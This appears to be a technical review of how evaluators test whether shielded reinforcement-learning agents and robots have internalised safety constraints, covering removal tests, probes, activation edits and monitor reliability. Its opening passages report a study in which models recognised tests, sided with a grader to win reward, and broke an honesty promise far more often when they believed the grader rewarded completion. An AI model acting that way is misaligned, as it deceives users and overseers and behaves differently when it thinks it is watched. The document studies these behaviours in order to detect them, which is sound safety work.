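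The researchers generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, about a fictional world in which the grader prefers one thing and the users prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on a set with the preferences reversed. The documents describe only what each party wants, never how an AI system behaves, so the model cannot simply imitate an example. The researchers used documents rather than a statement of the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve such a statement or recognise it as a test. Some models did recognise such statements as tests, and sided with users because they thought evaluators would reward this.

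In the simplest experiments the preferences concerned harmless matters of programming style, such as two ways of building a list. If R is the share of programs that use style f, the measurement is

R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f).

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The two parties must be opposed because, in preliminary trials with only one party, models inferred that the others must want the same thing, so a model might adopt the grader's style to please its users.

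To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open-weight model to please the grader, the users or the developer's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version had been trained to please. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest but could complete its work only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87 per cent of the time after reading that the grader rewarded completion and the leadership preferred honesty, and 9 per cent of the time after reading the reverse. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The change of belief therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late version and about 2 in the early one.

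### Beliefs about a shield

Højmark and colleagues suggest that the method could measure other dispositions that a model's awareness of being tested would obscure. Their definition of a grader includes a monitor that watches a model after deployment, which is close to a shield. An adaptation might train two copies of an agent on documents about two warehouses, A and B. One copy would learn that a shield checks every action in A and that B has no shield, and the other would learn the reverse. Both would then work in A with a real shield running, and evaluators would compare the actions they propose up to the shield's first correction.

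An agent that avoids the hazard for its own sake should propose the same actions whether or not it believes the shield is there. If it proposes more unsafe actions when it believes there is no shield, it resembles the shield-aware robot. An agent might instead be careless because it expects the shield to catch its mistakes, and careful when it believes that nothing will. An open removal test would make that agent look safe, even though it would propose unsafe actions under a shield.

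An agent might infer from the documents that a warehouse without a shield has no serious hazards, and so have a sensible reason to take more risks there. The documents for both warehouses should therefore describe the same dangers and attribute the missing shield to something irrelevant, such as a delayed delivery. Even then, the two copies might differ for some reason the evaluators overlooked, and the result would apply only to tasks like those tested. The method would also not work for a small network that steers a robot from camera images, since it cannot learn from documents. For that robot, the nearest equivalent is switching the status light.

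If the proposals don't change, the agent may be indifferent to the shield, or it may not have adopted the new belief. The second is a real possibility, since Højmark and colleagues found that their models seldom recalled the documents' claims in some environments. Evaluators can check for this by training another copy to be careful only when it believes a shield is present, then testing whether the same documents change that copy's behaviour. If they do, an agent whose proposals stay the same probably isn't responding to the shield, at least in those tasks, but it might still be avoiding red paint.

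## Hazard representations inside the network

Behavioural tests can rule out only the explanations that somebody has thought of, so evaluators can learn more by examining the network itself. A network turns each observation into numbers, layer by layer, and then into an action. If a robot stays on the path because it detects the drop, some of those numbers must carry information about the drop, and the action must depend on them. Evaluators use a probe to look for this information, then alter the numbers and record what the robot does to test whether its action depends on them.

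### Fitting a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a given fact from a network's activations, which are the outputs of its units. To build one for the walkway, investigators freeze the robot's network and record the activations of one layer at every step as a list of numbers, h. They label each step 1 if the robot is at the edge and 0 if it isn't. Then they choose a list of weights w and a constant b that bring

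p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

as close as possible to the labels. Here w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. Researchers call this a linear probe because its score is a weighted sum.

Suppose the layer has only two units, and fitting the probe gives w = (4, −2) and b = −2. On an edge step with activations (1.5, 0.5), the score is 6 − 1 − 2 = 3, so the estimated probability of a hazard is 95 per cent. On a step in the middle of the path, with activations (0.2, 0.4), the score is −2 and the estimated probability is 12 per cent.

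Investigators then test the probe on steps they did not use for fitting. Neighbouring steps are nearly identical, so each crossing has to go entirely into either the fitting set or the test set. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, split the data by episode for this reason. Raw accuracy can also be misleading, because only ten of every 100 steps on the walkway are at the edge, and a probe that always answered "safe" would be right 90 per cent of the time. Allchin reports how much of the possible improvement over this baseline a probe achieves, which is (accuracy − baseline)/(1 − baseline). A probe with 97 per cent accuracy on the walkway achieves 0.07/0.10, or 70 per cent.

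### Other reasons for a probe to succeed

A network with random weights still passes on much of its input in scrambled form. If a probe detects the drop as accurately from an untrained copy of the robot's network as from the trained one, training did not put the information there.

The probe may also have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with probes that read parts of speech from a language network called ELMo. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe could get them right only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang subtract accuracy on this control task from accuracy on the real one and call the difference selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and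 71.2 per cent on random labels, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5. Its accuracy on parts of speech is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, because it could learn random labels almost as well. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy on parts of speech.

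For the robot, investigators could build a control task by giving each patch of floor a random label that stays the same across visits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still treats high selectivity as a sign that a network encodes a property. Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained network with a random one, so the control score depends on the network as well as the probe. If the robot's network tracked its position precisely, a probe could easily learn the random floor labels, and selectivity would be low even if the network also encoded the drop. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control tasks are too artificial, since a lookup table can solve them for every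 word it has already seen.

A third control is to fit the same probe to the raw observation. In *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), a study of agents that follow spoken-style directions through buildings, depth-camera readings taken before an agent's first collision predicted it with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.85. Signals from the policies' own outputs scored 0.48 to 0.65. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance. Probes of the inner layers might have done better than the outputs. But a probe that scored 0.80 on such an agent would not show that the network had computed anything about danger, because the raw camera reading might score as high.

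### From a reading to a constraint

Suppose a probe passes all these checks. To conclude that the robot has internalised its constraint, an investigator still needs several premises:

- The trained network carries information that distinguishes the edge from the rest of the path.
- This information is about the drop, and not about red paint or the shield's rule.
- The policy uses the information when it chooses an action.
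- It uses the information to stay away from the drop.

A successful probe is evidence only that the network's activations contain the information. On the familiar walkway, the drop, the paint and the line on the shield's map are all in the same place, so a probe fitted there might be detecting any of them. Investigators can separate them by recording activations in simulated walkways that cover every combination of the three, then fitting a probe for each of the three.

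Even if a probe could read the drop perfectly from the network, that would not show that the policy uses this information. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still identified the tense of new sentences from one such network with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent for a network trained on all tenses and 50 per cent for guessing. Much of the information came from word representations that carried it before this training began. When the researchers started from random representations instead, accuracy for a similar network fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. A robot with a vision system already trained on photographs might likewise carry information about edges that its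 own training never required.

A language model can fail to act on much of what a probe can read from its activations. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked a small open model to identify which of 400 patient messages needed urgent attention. It flagged only 65 of the 144 dangerous cases (45 per cent), but a linear probe on its activations separated dangerous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98.

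The probe's AUROC of 0.98 and the 45 per cent figure are not directly comparable, since AUROC measures ranking and the 45 per cent depends on which words the researchers counted as a warning. The probe could also have relied partly on differences in who wrote the messages. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 dangerous messages for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patients. A probe that detected only who wrote a message would have an AUROC of about 0.83. That is below 0.98, so the model probably did carry information about danger that it failed to act on, but perhaps less than the 0.98 suggests.

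A policy might also use information about the drop for something other than avoiding it. Suppose a shield replaces every sidestep at the edge with a step forward, without penalty. A sidestep then wastes time in the middle of the path but moves the robot forward at the edge, so the robot could learn to detect the edge and propose sidesteps only there. Its network would represent the hazard and its actions would depend on that representation, yet it would rely entirely on the shield to keep it from falling.

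### When a probe fails

A linear probe can miss information that the network has. Suppose one unit outputs +1 if the drop is on the north side of the walkway and −1 if it is on the south side, and another outputs +1 if the robot faces east and −1 if it faces west. The drop is on the robot's right exactly when the two outputs have opposite signs. No weighted sum separates those cases from the others, so a linear probe would do no better than chance if all four combinations were equally common. A probe that could multiply the two outputs would be right every time, and a later layer of the network could be too.

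The remedy is a more flexible probe, but that reintroduces the risk of memorisation. In Allchin's study, a linear probe failed to recover the target fact in 106 of the tasks. A probe with a hidden layer also failed in 103 of those, so the linear form of the probe was rarely the problem in these networks. A probe may also fail because investigators picked the wrong layer or recorded too few dangerous steps. Training the network directly on the correct answers should reveal whether it is too small to represent the fact at all.

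### Changing what the network represents

To find out whether the policy uses a representation, investigators alter it and see whether the action changes. They can erase what a linear probe reads by removing the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w·h/‖w‖²)w.

In the two-unit example, ‖w‖² is 20. On the edge step, w·h is 5, so the edit subtracts a quarter of w and turns (1.5, 0.5) into (0.5, 1). In the middle of the path, w·h is already zero, so the edit changes nothing. After the edit, the probe gives a hazard probability of 12 per cent in both places. If the robot's probability of a sidestep at the edge rises sharply, its avoidance depended on the component that the edit removed.

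They can also make the network represent a hazard that isn't there. Adding a quarter of w to the activations in the middle of the path gives (1.2, −0.1), which the probe classifies as an edge with 95 per cent probability. A robot that uses this representation should now avoid sidestepping, even on firm ground. Unlike erasure, this is safe to try on a real robot if there is no drop nearby.

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports an early erasure experiment on an agent that played CoinRun, a platform game that later became a standard test of goal misgeneralisation. The agent had no shield and had to dodge circular saws and moving enemies to reach a coin. The researchers traced which activations in a middle layer raised or lowered the agent's estimate of success, rather than fitting a probe, and grouped them into directions that responded to particular objects.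 They then changed the next layer's weights so that it ignored the direction for saws.

Each version of the agent played 10,000 levels. Editing the agent's representation of saws raised the share of levels lost to saws from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while losses to left-moving enemies stayed at 0.16 per cent. The agent had evidently used this representation to avoid saws, and the edit had not simply made it worse at the game in general. A similar edit for left-moving enemies raised losses to them from 0.16 to 4.69 per cent.

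When the researchers made the saws invisible on the screen, the original agent lost 32.2 per cent of levels to them. By that standard, the edit removed only about 39 per cent of the agent's ability to avoid saws. Further attempts removed at most about half of that ability before they damaged others, so the network must have had other ways of detecting saws. If an erasure changes nothing, the policy may therefore still be responding to the hazard through a second representation.

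### Two studies of Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse onto marked targets. The player cannot pull, so one careless push can leave a box stuck against a wall and make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network that keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the grid. They fitted probes to predict what would happen later in the game, then edited the activations to change each probe's reading and counted how often the agent acted in line with the new reading.

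Their edit works like the added hazard on the walkway. It makes the smallest change to h that raises the probe's score to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + max(0, α − w·h) w/‖w‖².

If α is too low, nothing happens, and if it is too high, the agent acts at random, so the researchers searched for the best value for each probe. The table gives the results. F1 measures accuracy, taking into account both false alarms and missed cases, and a perfect score is 100. In the best-case column, an edit counts as successful if any of the alternatives the researchers tried took effect.

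| What the probe predicts | F1 | Agent acts on the edit, average | Agent acts on the edit, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move from a square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move from a square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

A probe's F1 score was a poor guide to whether edits based on it would succeed. The probe for the next box scored only 12 points lower than the probe for box directions, but edits based on it succeeded about a ninth as often. From the F1 scores alone, a reader might have concluded that the agent used all four facts.

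Many of the failed edits to box directions would have pushed a box where it could not reach its target. The agent tended to ignore those edits and follow the harmless ones, which is why the best-case figure is so much higher. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the edits failed because they changed only one square, while activations elsewhere still carried contradictory information. An edit at the edge of a robot's walkway might fail for the same reason, if other parts of the robot's network still represented the drop.

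Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a similar agent and obtained much larger effects. Their probes predicted the agent's future moves and box pushes far better from its activations than from the raw observations. They then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. At every step, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route. They also added the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long route, but only until the agent had made its first move or push there.

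After edits to the network's last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8 per cent of levels and pushed a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Control edits using random directions of about the same size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of levels, respectively. The 27.8 per cent figure is an average over five random directions with a standard deviation of 38 points, so some random edits must have redirected the agent very often. Any test of this kind needs a control with more than one random direction.

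The two studies seem to disagree about whether the agent uses predictions of its own movements. Taufeeque and colleagues changed those movements in only 7.1 per cent of cases, compared with 98.8 per cent for Bush and colleagues. The agents and the exact predictions differed, but the difference in edits probably matters more. Bush and colleagues repeatedly edited a whole route in levels where both routes led to a solution. Taufeeque and colleagues edited single squares in difficult puzzles, where most alternatives are bad. A small effect may therefore reflect a weak edit or a lack of good alternatives. To show that a robot does not use its representation of the drop, investigators would need an edit that had already worked in another robot.

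*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) identifies the parts of a navigating agent's hidden state that correlate most strongly with direction and obstacles. Replacing them with signals that matched the agent's physical path shortened its routes and raised its success rate. The agent's actions therefore depended on these parts, but the same parts carried information about both direction and obstacles, so the improvement does not show how much of the effect came from obstacle information alone.

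### When reward teaches an agent about hidden facts

In these experiments, the agents needed the information to earn their reward. Allchin studied when reward alone is enough to make an agent encode a fact it needs. Each task is a machine with a few states, and each symbol, such as a 0 or a 1, can move it to another state. In the simplest case, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The agent picks about half the symbols and the rest are random. It sees every symbol but never the state, and it earns a reward of 1 if the machine finishes in an accepted state. Because the machine is fully known, Allchin can calculate the best possible success rate and label every step for a probe.

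The algorithm made a large difference. On the odd-or-even task, agents trained with A2C, a basic policy-gradient method, reached 66 per cent of the best possible success rate, no better than random play. The probe was only one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common state. Five times as much training did not help on this task, but on a task about divisibility by three it raised success from 51 to 95 per cent of the best possible rate and the probe's advantage over guessing from 2 to 34 percentage points.

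Allchin then trained agents with PPO on 153 randomly generated machines. In 103 of them, every symbol sent different states to different states, so no symbol erased the past and the agent had to keep a running count. The probe recovered on average less than half of the available improvement over guessing in 86 of these machines, but in only 20 of the other 50. The same kind of network learned the states when Allchin trained it directly on the answers, so the networks were large enough. One possible explanation is that later random symbols scramble the effect of an early choice, so the final reward carries almost no information about whether that choice suited the state.

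A shield can weaken the connection between the hazard and the reward in a similar way. If it replaces a fatal sidestep with a step forward without penalising the robot, the reward at the edge no longer depends on whether the robot treats the edge as dangerous. Training would then probably do little to make the network represent the drop.

However, a robot can usually observe a drop, whereas Allchin's agents could not observe the state. In a version of the divisibility-by-five task, an extra symbol revealed the state on a tenth of the steps. The probe then beat guessing by 38 points, compared with 14 when the extra symbol was pure noise. A probe might therefore easily detect a visible drop from a shielded robot's activations, even if the robot did not need that information.

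Allchin also tested whether the agents used the information the probe decoded. In one task, the probe could decode the state although the agents performed well below optimal. Editing the activations along the probe's direction changed the agent's preferred action as expected in 4 to 47 per cent of cases, depending on the random seed, compared with 4 to 7 per cent for random directions of the same size. Only three of the five agents were more sensitive to the probe's direction than to a random one. Identical training had produced some agents that used the state and others that showed no sign of using it, so a result for one shielded robot may not hold for another trained in the same way.

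In seven agents that Allchin trained to predict the state as an extra task, the edits worked in 32 to 68 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 21 per cent for random directions. Such extra tasks look promising for shielded agents, but Allchin's agents earned more reward by using the state, whereas an agent that always has its mask gains nothing by using predictions of forbidden actions to avoid them.

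### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have fitted a hazard probe to an agent trained behind a safety shield, or erased a hazard representation from one. In the closest work, Zabounidis and colleagues found that activations in states where a mask allowed an action stayed closely correlated with those in states where the mask blocked it. Their masks mostly blocked useless actions, such as descending where there were no stairs. One of their masked networks earned an average return of 45.6 in Craftax with the true mask and −0.9 without it. A network that had also learned to predict the mask earned 43.2 when its own predictions replaced the true mask.

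A probe may be able to tell the two kinds of state apart even when their activation patterns are highly correlated. Suppose a layer has 100 units, half at +1 and half at −1, and only one of them changes sign at the edge. The correlation between the two patterns is about 0.98, but a probe could separate them perfectly by reading that one unit. Low correlation can also be misleading. In networks trained without a mask, the correlation for descending fell to about 0.3, lower than in the networks that learned to predict the mask. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute this to the policy having suppressed the action rather than to knowledge of where it was valid.

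The lava grids that Pranger and Könighofer provide would suit the missing experiment, and their software's risk calculations could supply the labels for a probe. Investigators could train four groups of agents:

- without a shield, and with a penalty for touching lava
- with a mask
- with a shield that replaces unsafe actions at no cost
- with the same shield and an intervention penalty

Each group would need ten or more seeds, because identically trained agents can differ a lot. The layout should change between episodes. Hilton and colleagues found that an agent trained on only 100 levels relied on features that were hard to interpret, often irrelevant background objects. However, they call the connection between varied training and interpretable features highly unproven.

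All the networks should process the same observations, including some from squares too close to the lava for a shielded agent to have entered. If each agent supplied its own observations, the shielded agents would have fewer dangerous ones, and their probes might do worse for that reason alone. Investigators would compare each probe with probes of the same kind trained on an untrained network's activations, on random labels, and on the raw observations.

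Next, the researchers would erase what the probe reads and calculate how the probability of forbidden actions changes. They can do this from recorded observations, so no agent has to enter the lava. They would repeat the calculation after erasing several random directions of the same size instead, and check that the agent still behaves normally far from any lava. They should also fit a new probe after the erasure, since the network may contain a second representation like the one Hilton and colleagues' agent seems to have had.

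For example, erasure might raise the unshielded agent's probability of stepping into lava from 0.1 to 15 per cent and leave the masked agent's at 11 per cent. The unshielded agent would then have been using its representation of lava to stay safe. The masked agent's result would be less informative, because an agent that already steps towards lava 11 per cent of the time has little avoidance to lose. Masked agents that rarely propose forbidden actions are a more useful comparison. If erasure leaves their proposals unchanged too, they probably avoid lava only because they prefer some other action. If erasure makes their proposals safer, they have been using the representation to rely on the shield.

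Agents trained with an intervention penalty need a further test, because they may represent the shield's rule instead of the lava. Investigators could add test layouts in which the shield's map is wrong, fit separate probes for the lava and the map, and erase each representation in turn. If the agent's proposals change only when the map representation is erased, the agent has learned to avoid penalties. However, the two representations may lie along almost the same direction, since nothing in training required the network to separate them. Investigators could not then use erasure to distinguish the two explanations, and would have to rely on how the agent behaves where the map is wrong.

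It would be especially useful to know whether masked agents represent lava as clearly as unshielded ones but do not use the representation. If so, they would already have the information a safe policy needs, and a little training with the mask partly off might be enough to teach them to act on it. That could help explain why agents in Carr and colleagues' experiment had so few accidents when their shield switched off gradually.

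## Whether internalisation matters when the shield stays on

Evaluators switch off shields and probe networks to find out how an agent would act on its own. If nobody will ever switch the shield off, engineers may reasonably not care about the answer. As long as the shield works, the shield-reliant robot crosses the walkway as safely as the hazard-avoiding one. A recent proof implies that the shield-reliant robot need not perform worse either.

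### The best that any safe policy can do

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that must never enter a failure state, even with a tiny probability. There is a largest set of states from which the agent can stay safe for ever. The paper defines a perfect filter as one that always outputs an action that keeps the agent inside this set, and never changes a proposed action that would already do so. Such a filter therefore prevents every violation and restricts the agent as little as possible. The paper also assumes that training starts inside the set, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment and the filter stay the same over time. The filter used in training must also run in deployment.

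Under these assumptions, an agent that learns to maximise reward with the filter on performs as well as the best policy that never breaks the constraint.

The proof compares what the best proposal earns with what the best safe action earns. Suppose that at the edge of the walkway a step forward earns 1, standing still earns 0, and the filter turns a sidestep into a step forward. The three possible proposals then earn 1, 0 and 1, and the two safe actions earn 1 and 0, so the maximum is 1 in both cases. The two maxima are equal for any perfect filter, because its possible outputs are exactly the safe actions.

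They still agree when the agent takes later rewards into account. The best achievable value V of a state satisfies

V(s) = max [r + γ × (average V of the next state)],

where the maximum is over filtered proposals in one problem and over safe actions in the other. Both problems therefore have the same equation, and since γ is below 1, it has only one solution. If training stops within ε of the best return behind the filter, the filtered agent is within ε of the best safe policy.

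This argument does not require the agent's own proposals to be safe. A robot that proposes the fatal sidestep at every step along the edge is as close to optimal as one that always proposes a step forward.

Oh and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or circle quickly inside a walled square. One of their filters simulated each proposed action to check that a backup policy could still bring the car safely to a stop. It allowed no violations in training with any of five seeds, and agents trained with it received at least as much reward as agents trained without a filter.

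### Training with the filter and keeping it

*Turning Safety into Competence* extends the proof to two-player games in which both players keep to safe policies, and tests the idea on a contest between four-legged robots. Each robot tries to reach the far end of a 5.2-metre-long field before its opponent, and loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a filter against an adversary that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the playing policy with the filter on and no penalty for corrections. They also tested policies from four training methods that used no filter, both without the filter and with it added afterwards. The table gives results for two of the four, and for a second game in which one robot attacks and the other defends.

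| Training | Race: wins | Race: no violation | Attack and defence: wins | Attack and defence: no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the filter, which stays on | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Game ends at a violation, no filter | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| The same, filter added afterwards | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Penalty for violations, no filter | 52.8% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 68.9% |
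| The same, filter added afterwards | 53.5% | 89.2% | 41.6% | 76.6% |

Adding the filter after training usually made the robots safer, but it did little for their win rate in the race and often lowered it in the other game. The researchers explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions, which triggered corrections, while a policy trained behind the filter learns to "cooperate with the filter" and avoid unnecessary overrides. Filters can cause similar problems in much simpler systems. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) note that adding a filter to a stable controller can make the system circle endlessly or settle in the wrong place, so they adjust the controller and the filter together.

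"Cooperation" need not mean internalisation. *Turning Safety into Competence* doesn't report how often the filter intervened on the policies trained with it, or how those policies performed with it off. They developed feints and sudden turns earlier than the others, which the researchers attribute to the filter braking or steadying the robot whenever it approached danger. That sounds more like skilful reliance on the filter than avoidance of danger. It also worked on hardware, where the robot scored in seven of ten attacks against a human opponent and committed a violation in two of the ten.

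In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) also learn the filter from experience. One network estimates the worst harm that would follow from an action if the robot then behaved as safely as possible. Another makes small corrections to proposed actions whose estimated harm is too high. The task policy trains through this filter on the task reward alone.

The filter was tested on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to walk without any part of its body entering a protected area, such as the space around a person. With the filter, the robot stayed out in all but two of 4,096 episodes (99.95 per cent). An ordinary walking policy with no filter stayed out in 80.4 per cent. The filtered robot achieved 97 per cent of that policy's return.

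Training through the filter seems to matter here too. When Zhang and colleagues trained the task policy in a car-circling task without exposing it to the filter's corrections, return fell from 19.2 to 9.0 and the safety rate from 100 to 98.4 per cent.

If the filter stays on, these results support judging the policy and filter together by their accident rate and task performance. A removal test would penalise a policy for depending on something it will always have.

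### When the shield is not perfect

Nobody can compute a perfect filter for most robots. Oh and colleagues say the exact method does not scale beyond six continuous state dimensions, while the car's observations had at least 40. In an environment with enough randomness, there may also be no state from which safety is certain, in which case the theorem does not apply.

FAITH was designed to handle situations where no action is safe. When the researchers pushed the humanoid at the start of each episode, it sometimes let itself fall away from the protected area, and it stayed out in 85.5 per cent of episodes. The figure for the best competing filter was 84.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

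A policy may learn to avoid some of the hazards that its shield misses. Oh and colleagues tested a second filter that relied on a learned estimate of which states were safe, and errors in that estimate allowed some violations in training. Each violation ended the episode and lost the agent future reward, which gave it a reason to avoid the unsafe states that the filter missed. But if engineers build the training simulator from the same mistaken map as the shield, the robot walks unharmed over the drop that the map omits and learns nothing about it.

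Sensor errors can affect the policy and the shield at the same time. FAITH's hardware version scans its surroundings 10 times a second but acts 50 times, and both networks use the latest scan. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 15 centimetres between scans, so the distance both networks rely on can be wrong by that much.

A shield can also be too slow, or fast but unhelpful. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a grid and then put new obstacles across its usual route. A basic shield that replaced dangerous moves with stopping kept the agent safe but left it permanently stuck. A shield that looked further ahead found a way round, but took about 1.2 seconds of computation per move, or 1.8 seconds with one more step of lookahead, on grids of at most 49 squares. FAITH's correction network avoids such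 delays and was 18 times faster than searching among sampled actions, but it has no formal guarantee.

Finally, engineers may reuse the policy in a machine that has no shield, where the removal results apply in full. Even if the machine has a different shield, the policy and that shield are a new pair, and the touchdown game suggests that a policy can perform badly behind a filter it did not train with.

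### Two layers with the same blind spot

Engineers often defend an imperfect shield as one of two layers of protection. Suppose the policy alone would fail on 1 per cent of hazards, the shield also fails on 1 per cent, and an accident happens only if both fail. If the failures are independent, there are 100 accidents per million hazards (0.01 × 0.01). If both fail on exactly the same hazards, there are 10,000 per million, the same as with one layer, so the second layer prevents no accidents.

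In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues call it well known that engineers cannot assume independence. The two layers can fail together even if neither copies the other. Suppose a tenth of hazards occur in fog, where each layer fails 10 per cent of the time, and neither ever fails in clear weather. Each layer then fails on 1 per cent of all hazards. Even if their failures in fog are independent, both fail on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, of all hazards, which is ten times the 0.01 per cent found by multiplying their overall failure rates.

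*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists reasons to doubt an argument that a monitor makes a system safe. They include reliance on a shared system such as GPS, sensors that perform poorly in the same situations, and monitors that go out of date as sensors degrade or surroundings change.

Learning from the shield can make the overlap worse. Suppose a robot initially proposes a fatal action at each of 100 drops, and the shield's map omits one of them. The shield prevents 99 falls. An intervention penalty then teaches the robot to stop making the 99 proposals that the shield corrects. The policy's failure rate decreases from 100 per cent to 1 per cent and the interventions stop, but the robot still falls at the unmapped drop, so learning the shield's rule has prevented no accidents. A robot that had learned to avoid the hazard itself would have stopped there. Internalisation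 can therefore matter even if the shield is never removed.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for a related effect in a simulated car with a neural network as its driver. A separate monitor used a laser scanner to detect obstacles and trigger emergency braking. They tested the driver at several stages of training, recorded its crashes without the monitor, then replayed the same journeys with the monitor's braking enabled for the last two seconds before each crash. They found that a better driver could reduce the share of crashes the monitor prevented, and that further training could make the driver safer but the car as a whole less safe.

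Suppose an early driver would crash 100 times over a given distance without a safety monitor, and the monitor prevents 90 crashes, leaving 10. A better driver would crash 20 times over the same distance, but in situations that the monitor handles badly, so the monitor prevents 8 crashes and leaves 12. Engineers who assumed that the monitor would still prevent 90 per cent of crashes would have predicted 2. Terrosi and colleagues therefore recommend testing the whole system.

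Multiplying probabilities is legitimate in one special case. Littlewood and Rushby's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2011) considers a fallible component paired with one so simple and thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect. The chance that both fail is then at most the first component's failure rate times the probability that the second is imperfect. If a policy fails on 1 per cent of hazards and engineers are justifiably 99 per cent sure that the shield has no faults, the bound is 0.01 per cent. The policy's failure rate has to come from tests against real hazards, because counting failures by the shield's own rule would miss those that the policy and shield share. A small shield that engineers have verified might qualify for this argument, but a large learned filter is very unlikely to.

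### The case for leaving the filter out

Some designers prefer not to use a filter at run time. Yang and colleagues argue that explicit filters are hard to deploy on humanoid robots because computing power is limited and estimates of the robot's state are noisy. A trained policy can instead learn to choose safe actions directly from noisy observations.

In *PAC-MAN*, Yang, Li and Ames (2026) tested this with a humanoid that dodges balls using a depth camera on its head. A ball takes about 0.6 seconds to arrive, and contact with any part of the body counts as a hit. In simulated sessions of repeated throws, a policy trained without a safety reward succeeded on 86 per cent of throws. A simple reward for keeping every body part clear of the ball raised this to 89 per cent. A more demanding reward, based on how much a whole-body filter would correct the robot's joint movements, lowered it to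 76 per cent. With that filter left on, success rose to 90 per cent, but the filter needed the ball's exact position, which the real robot's camera could not supply.

The best filter-free policy was almost as good as a filter with perfect information. The filter had a clearer advantage when the researchers reset the robot after every throw, at 97 per cent against 90. A policy cannot internalise a rule that its observations do not allow it to follow, and Yang, Li and Ames suspect that the demanding reward failed because the robot could not see the ball well enough to track it. When a movable camera kept the ball in view, the same training reached 90 per cent without a filter.

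On hardware, the robot with the simpler reward and no filter dodged 19 of 20 throws, so the true rate at which it gets hit could be as high as 22 per cent. Its policy also depends on a ball tracker. If the tracker loses the ball, the policy receives an image with no ball in it, and a filter that used the same tracker would also miss the ball.

If accurate positions are available, the case for leaving the filter out is much weaker. In Yang and colleagues' navigation task with random disturbances, leaving the filter on cut the failure rate from 8.3 to 1.0 per cent. The disturbances affected the robot's movement, not its information about obstacles, so the task did not test the noisy sensing that motivates their design.

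### What each deployment needs

The evidence that engineers need depends on what will protect the agent when it is in use.

| Deployment | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Simple, verified shield that always runs | Checks that its model and sensors match the real hazards; accident rate and task performance of the pair |
| Learned or fallible shield that always runs | The same, plus the policy's failure rate on hazards that the shield misses |
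| Shield that may switch off or disengage | Removal tests, including removal partway through a task and close to a hazard |
| No shield | Removal tests with the real sensors, in altered environments, and searches for rare failures |
| New policy, new shield or further training | Fresh tests of the new pair |

The policy's failure rate on missed hazards is the hardest of these to measure, because an ordinary removal test mostly covers hazards the shield would have caught. Evaluators can create missed hazards in a simulator by deleting drops from the shield's map or delaying its sensor readings, while leaving the shield on.

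This can also greatly reduce the testing needed. To show directly that a pair has an accident on at most 0.01 per cent of hazards, evaluators would need about 30,000 hazards without an accident. If they already know that the shield misses no more than 1 per cent of hazards, they need only about 300 missed hazards without a policy failure. But those 300 have to resemble the hazards that the shield will miss in use, and engineers probably don't know exactly which those are, because they would have fixed the shield if they did.
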